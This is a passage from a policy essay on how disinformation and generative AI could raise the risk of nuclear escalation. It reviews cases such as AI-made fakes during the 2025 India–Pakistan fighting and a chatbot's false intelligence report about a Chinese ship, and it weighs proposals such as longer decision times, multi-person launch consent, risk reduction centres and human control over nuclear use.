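Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear weapons, describes a different limit, which the book calls blowback. Russian officials spread the false story that American missile defences in Romania and Poland could be converted to launch nuclear missiles at Russia's leaders. According to Jablanski and colleagues, Russian arms control negotiators came to believe it and cited it as an American breach of existing agreements. Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke suggest that governments which notice this danger may hold back from such campaigns. The danger would not restrain a government that only wants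 to cause confusion. In a crisis, blowback is itself dangerous, because a leader who believes his own side's propaganda will overestimate the threat. Loehrke told Movroydis that Lewis was "not conclusive", but had raised an interesting question about lies that their tellers can no longer control.

The three authors also write that false information cannot cancel out differences in material power, and that a weak state is unlikely to talk a strong one out of using its forces. This is a good reason to doubt that propaganda can win a confrontation. It is less reassuring about accidental war, because a strong state could start one by misunderstanding its rival.

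### What generative AI changes

The 2020 book is much more about social media than AI. Its contributors discuss bots, which are automated accounts that repeat and amplify messages. Jablanski and colleagues include fake video and audio among the tools to expect in future. Since then, AI that generates text, images and sound has made false content cheaper to produce and easier to tailor.

Lin has done the most to update the argument. In March 2026 he published *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine on nuclear and other global risks. The Genetic Literacy Project reposted extracts in April under a new title about AI-enabled corruption of the information environment. Lin argues that language models produce enormous volumes of deceptive content and require far less expertise, so more people can use them to deceive.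 He also considers accurate but misleading information dangerous, as well as material that merely distracts.

His point about volume extends Loehrke's idea of limited bandwidth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government's crisis team can check 50 reports an hour and that 100 arrive, 90 of them true. If the team picks at random, it will check about 45 true reports. If an opponent adds 900 fakes, the team can check only one report in 20 and will reach four or five true ones, even if it recognises every fake it opens.

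A real team would start with its own radars and agents rather than pick at random, so a flood of anonymous posts would slow it down much less. A leader who already ignores nearly everything online would also lose little if there were ten times as much of it. A few convincing imitations of trusted sources may therefore be more dangerous than a large volume of posts. Tailoring messages to their audience matters for the same reason. The Corbyn adverts required people who knew their target, but according to The Cairo Review's *The War over Wartime Narratives*, AI agents can write thousands of narratives at once, each for a different audience.

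During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, social media users shared AI-made satellite images, invented footage of strikes and a fake recording in which a Pakistani commander declared a nuclear alert, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (2025). This is the most relevant case so far because an Indian leader who believed the recording would have had reason to fear imminent nuclear use. Others debunked the fakes, and the fighting ended without the use of nuclear weapons. The case shows that people will make such material in a crisis between nuclear powers, but it does not show that the fakes changed any leader's decision.

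Disinformation can also influence leaders who do not believe it. In October 2022 Russia alleged that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, reports that the researcher Polina Sinovets argues Vladimir Putin promoted the story, partly with deepfakes, to justify in advance a possible Russian nuclear strike. Russia was trying to withdraw 20,000 to 30,000 troops from southern Kherson at the time and wanted to deter attacks on them. If Sinovets is right, Western governments could disbelieve the allegation and still fear that Russia was preparing an excuse for a nuclear strike. Better deepfakes would add little to such a threat, since its force came from Russia's nuclear arsenal.

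Much of the remaining case for alarm consists of scenarios and expert judgement. Lin sets out three hypothetical crises: one over Taiwan, one between the United States and North Korea, and one in Europe that begins with a NATO exercise (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). They help show how a falsehood seen on a screen might affect a decision, but they cannot support his further claim that synthetic content "often" has more impact than traditional intelligence, which would require a count of real cases. In October, Slovic and Lin (2026) argued in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could start a nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming decision makers with information.

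Some serving officials share the concern. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reported that an American special operations leader had said AI-enabled deception makes a large conflict more likely. In December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned that AI could amplify Russian disinformation, according to *MI6 Warns AI Could Amplify Russia’s Information War Against the West* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026). These officials see secret evidence, so their warnings deserve some weight, but outsiders cannot check them.

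AI may also weaken a distinction the 2020 argument relied on, between unchecked information online and vetted information from officials. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) notes that language models occasionally answer questions with links to material from foreign influence operations. An aide who uses a chatbot to prepare a briefing could pass such material to a leader who never looks at social media.

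Official channels can spread an AI's mistakes even when nobody is trying to deceive. In September 2026, CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format seems to have made it look reliable.

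Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. They had time to reread the evidence because ships move slowly. One of CNN's four sources said the report "almost started a war", which is that person's guess about how China would have reacted. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that people directly supervised the chatbot throughout.

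## Measures proposed to lower the risk of nuclear use

The officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship had time to reread the evidence, but a president warned of a missile attack might not. In their chapter, Loehrke, Harold Trinkunas and Herbert Lin proposed giving leaders longer to decide, requiring more than one person to approve a launch, and improving the information leaders receive. They acknowledged that useful countermeasures were hard to imagine while researchers understood the problem so poorly.

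### More time to decide

A Russian land-based missile takes half an hour to arrive, and the president has only part of that time to decide how to respond. Suppose, with invented figures, that sensors take eight minutes to detect and confirm an attack, and officers take six more to assess it and brief the president. Sending the order and getting the missiles clear of their silos takes another six. That leaves the president ten minutes to decide.

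Trinkunas and colleagues suggest modernising command systems, which could shorten the other three stages. If new equipment saved two minutes at each, the president would have 16 minutes instead of ten. That would help, as long as the equipment does not skip the checks that catch false alarms.

Their other options would remove the deadline for launching the silo missiles before an attack destroys them. If US policy no longer required the ability to launch on warning, the president could wait for the first explosions, which would show whether the attack was real, and retaliate from submarines hours or days later. Retiring the silo missiles would also remove the deadline. With mobile launchers, the urgent decision would be whether to disperse them, and the president could reverse that order if the alarm proved false.

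A false alarm in November 1979, caused by a training tape loaded into an operational American warning computer, shows why the time matters. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic training tape reproduces everything the sensors would show. Only someone who could look beyond that data had a chance of noticing the mistake.

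The chapter leaves out the serious case for keeping the silos. The United States has about 400 missiles in silos across five states. An attacker who aimed two warheads at each would need 800, more than half of the 1,550 that New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian arsenals, allowed each side to deploy. Without the silos, the attacker could concentrate on a few submarine ports and bomber bases. Defenders of the silos also see them as insurance in case a rival learns to find submarines at sea. This argument is a problem for Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke, because without silos the United States would depend more heavily on the submarines and mobile launchers that they fear AI could reveal.

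Mobile launchers have also been unpopular at home. In the late 1970s the US government planned to move its new MX missiles among thousands of shelters in Nevada and Utah, but it abandoned the plan in 1981 amid local opposition.

Keeping the silos but dropping the requirement to launch on warning would avoid most of these problems. The three authors say their options would give adversaries less reason to attack suddenly, but that is doubtful here, because a rival who expected the missiles to stay in their silos might find them a more tempting target. But the submarines could still retaliate, so this looks like the least risky option as long as they stay hidden.

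None of the options would lengthen a missile's flight time. A missile fired from a nearby submarine could arrive in the eight minutes that Jennifer Spindel mentions, before the officers in the invented example had begun their assessment, and faster equipment would not solve that problem. A president who did not have to launch on warning could wait, but the government would need a reliable way to pass authority to a successor. Otherwise, an attacker might hope to prevent retaliation by killing the president.

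The United States has not adopted these options, and the US Air Force has been developing a new silo-based missile, the Sentinel. Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that promotes arms control and disarmament. In July 2026 he was still urging nuclear-armed states, in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Lin has become more guarded since 2020. He wrote in 2025 that getting rid of vulnerable missiles would obviously reduce the danger from false warnings, but he did not say whether the United States should do it.

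### Consent from more than one person

An American president can order a nuclear strike alone. Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke want countries to stop giving one person this power, because people differ in how readily they make snap judgements and how easily influence operations sway them. As an example, they cite a 2017 proposal by Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University. Before a president could initiate a nuclear strike, the defence secretary would have to certify that it was a valid military necessity, and the attorney general would have to certify that it was legal.

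Critics worry about delay. If the White House could reach each official in time in 95 per cent of cases, and their absences were unrelated, it would reach both in only about 90 per cent. An enemy might also try to block a response by killing one of them or cutting off their communications. Named deputies would reduce both problems.

Speed matters much less if the rule covers only a strike that the United States starts, since a president who is not under attack can usually wait for a lawyer. But a president who launches on a false warning believes that he or she is retaliating, and would probably skip the extra certificates, even though the United States would be starting the war. The rule would therefore protect better against an impulsive president than against a faulty sensor, unless the government also gave up launch on warning.

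The other main objection is that the president is commander in chief, so Congress cannot give the president's subordinates a veto over military orders. Supporters can reply that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and that a nuclear first strike would surely begin one. Even if the courts allowed the rule, a determined president might get around it, because the president appoints both officials and could replace them with people willing to sign. That would take time and alert other people. The proposal had not changed American practice by July 2026, when Kimball still described a "handful of humans" as having sole authority to order nuclear use.

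### Checking the information that reaches leaders

Requiring a second person's approval helps less if both people have read the same false report. Trinkunas and colleagues propose attaching information assessment teams to senior decision makers because unchecked claims can reach a leader just before a decision. Team members would know how influence operations work and why people fall for them, and would help the leader judge new information as it came in.

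The authors thought this more practical than protecting a whole population, which could bring accusations of partisanship, though the teams could face the same accusations. A leader who dislikes their judgement can ignore them, and one who trusts them too much gives a few aides great power over what he or she believes. The teams would also need to watch official channels, since a team that examined only outside information would have missed the false report about the Chinese ship.

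Governments may still be at an earlier stage than this. In October 2025, Su, Wan and colleagues recommended training diplomats and military staff to recognise AI-generated content. They made the recommendation in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies armaments and arms control.

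For the wider public, Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke would rather change how social media companies make money than regulate what people say. American courts strongly protect speech under the First Amendment, so a government might have more success requiring platforms to show where material comes from. Platforms earn more when users stay longer, so they have little reason to show users accurate information that those users dislike. The three writers thought companies might accept uniform rules that limited their liability. But they could not offer a profitable business model that would also slow the spread of false information, and they called finding one a key research problem.

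The European Union has moved in this direction with its Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. The Act requires the largest platforms to keep public archives of adverts and to assess the risks their services create. Such an archive would have made the adverts aimed at Jeremy Corbyn easier to discover, but it would not have helped with Donald Trump's threats to North Korea, because everyone already knew they came from him.

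### Suggestions from the 2019 workshop

Participants in the workshop on military AI worried that competition would push armed forces to use systems before testing them properly. According to Melanie Sisson's summary in the UNODA volume, they wanted industry and governments to adopt common test procedures, and governments to tell one another about new military uses of AI. Governments have a strong reason to refuse, because test results would show an opponent where a system fails.

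A government could describe how it tests without publishing the results. Williams (2026) proposes roughly this in *Reducing Nuclear Risks*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Nuclear-armed states would voluntarily fill in a form explaining how they assess and manage the risks of new technology. However, a careless government could fill in the form as convincingly as a careful one.

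The participants also wanted shared terms and more training across professions, so that engineers would understand international relations and officials would understand what AI can and cannot do. They suggested including companies on the committees that review new weapons. The companies know the technology best, but they may be selling it. Kimball argues that the people who profit from AI cannot be relied on to restrain it, though he thinks they have a moral duty to help.

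Workshop participants generally agreed that the United Nations offered useful forums for negotiations between states. According to Spindel's introduction, the Chinese paper was more sceptical, noting that more than 40 proposals for AI ethics guidelines already existed.

Progress since then has been slow. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that would keep command systems containing AI under human control. Kimball describes separate UN exchanges on military AI as inconclusive. He adds that a series of international summits on the subject, most recently in A Coruña in 2026, has lacked American, Russian and Chinese support. In August 2026, seven years after the workshop recommended better training, Williams was still proposing courses for diplomats.

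### Risk reduction centres

The Stanley Center has also published *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), a study of two offices, one in the US State Department and one in Russia's defence ministry, that exchange messages over a secure line day and night. Washington and Moscow agreed to create them in September 1987. By 2023 the American centre was handling messages under 13 agreements with Russia and more than 50 other partners, and the United States and Russia had exchanged over 25,000 notifications under New START.

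Most messages are routine. A message might announce a missile test in a format that both governments have already agreed on, so no leader has to decide whether to call. The staff also test the line every two hours. Each side can therefore trust that a message is genuine and will reach the right people.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov compare two incidents to show what the centres can do. On 11 September 2001 the United States put its forces on high alert after the terrorist attacks, while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. The deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, used the risk reduction centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". In 1995 Norwegian scientists told Russia's foreign ministry that they would launch a research rocket, but the message never reached the defence ministry. Russian radars detected the launch, and President Boris Yeltsin and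 his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear strike.

The two incidents differed in other ways, which weakens the comparison as evidence that the centres are useful. Relations were fairly good in 2001, and Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to call President Bush and offer help, so Russia might have understood the alert without the message. In 1995 the failure happened inside the Russian government. Gottemoeller and Zhukov reasonably assume that a notice sent to the centre in the defence ministry would have reached the radar operators, but nobody can test this. They admit that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented accidental nuclear escalation.

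The centres were also never meant to stop deliberate threats, such as Russia's during the war in Ukraine, but they kept exchanging routine notifications after the invasion. In 2022 and 2023 the United States sent 1,182 notifications under New START and received 891. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, and the United States stopped sending its own notifications that June. Both countries said they would keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

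Gottemoeller and Zhukov want Britain, France and China to set up similar centres. The five countries would begin with briefings on how existing links work, then agree to notify one another of ballistic missile launches, and later build a common network with a special message for emergencies. Russia and China already exchange launch notices, which could provide a model. Gottemoeller and Zhukov expect China to need persuading, because its officials are not used to routine communication without constant supervision from above. India and Pakistan, which already notify each other of missile tests, could also build centres of their own.

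New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States had not replied to Russia's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits. The day before the treaty expired, an analyst told The Washington Times (2026) that the United States no longer received notifications under it. New START accounted for about two-fifths of the American centre's messages in 2022, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov's appendix, so the channel has lost much of its traffic. But the agreements that created the centres and required launch notices did not expire with the treaty. It is unclear from public statements how much the two governments still use the line.

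The United States has also proposed launch notices and crisis communication among all five countries. The State Department said in May that these efforts "have not yet gained consensus", according to the Congressional Research Service's 2026 report *Nuclear Risk Reduction*. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

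### Human control and limits on AI

The best-known measure aimed specifically at AI is the November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia repeated the principle for their own forces in reports to the 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Kimball. The five main nuclear powers broadly accept it, but Su and colleagues note that these states have never made a formal joint declaration of it.

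Such a promise rules out a machine that launches by itself, but Lin points out that it rules out little else. Software could process the sensor data, judge that an attack was under way and recommend a response, and a president who knew only what the software had reported could approve the launch. A human would still have made the decision. Adding a defence secretary and an attorney general would help little if they relied on the same software. Lin prefers terms such as "meaningful human control", which at least make governments discuss what the person is supposed to do.

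Some states without nuclear weapons also object to the principle. Su and colleagues report that officials from these states feared it would make nuclear use seem legitimate as long as a human ordered it. The United States left the principle out of a 2023 declaration on military AI while seeking wider support.

Kimball wants "firebreaks", safeguards that stop a command system from taking any step towards nuclear use without human approval. Under his proposals, warning software would have no physical connection to the systems that launch weapons. Governments would not use AI to choose nuclear targets, and they would report regularly to an international group of experts. Physical separation would stop a software error from launching a missile directly, but a frightened officer could still pass the error on in a briefing.

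Lin is less strict about targeting. He thinks AI could help choose targets long before a war, when people have time to check its suggestions, but that using it during an attack would be much more dangerous. This distinction makes sense for catching errors, but a target list that officers reviewed carefully in peacetime may be out of date in a war, when commanders would be tempted to let the software revise it.

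SIPRI's researchers doubt that states will accept broad bans on useful military technology. They suggest starting with a ban on autonomous systems that carry nuclear weapons, since no country is thought to operate one yet. The ban might have to cover any vehicle able to carry either nuclear or conventional arms, so that states could not evade it by relabeling a nuclear system as conventional. Russia would probably object because of its Poseidon underwater drone. The researchers also propose hotlines for incidents involving AI, perhaps between India and Pakistan, and rules for how armed forces behave near each other, modeled on a 1972 US-Soviet agreement on avoiding incidents at sea.

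Lin argues that nobody could verify international limits on military AI. Satellites could see the submarines and silos that earlier treaties covered, but they cannot see software. An inspector would need to see the code actually running on a computer, and a government could easily disguise the code's purpose. A state that kept its promise would also give up useful technology without knowing whether its rival had done the same. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 supports his caution. It provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it with a huge secret weapons programme.

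This argument is strongest against promises not to use AI to search for submarines or mobile launchers, and weaker against rules on behaviour, because a navy can notice when another country's drone follows its submarine too closely. States can also limit AI in their own nuclear systems without an agreement, and have reason to, because they would suffer from their own mistakes. Lin recommends using AI first for tasks such as maintenance, where errors do little damage and people have time to find them.

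Kimball considers national policies inadequate because a later government can change them. A government that restrains itself also remains exposed to a rival's faulty warning system. He proposes that the five main nuclear powers freeze the number of their long-range missile launchers and bombers. Other countries could use satellites to check that they comply. But a freeze would not stop the five powers from using AI to find an opponent's launchers.
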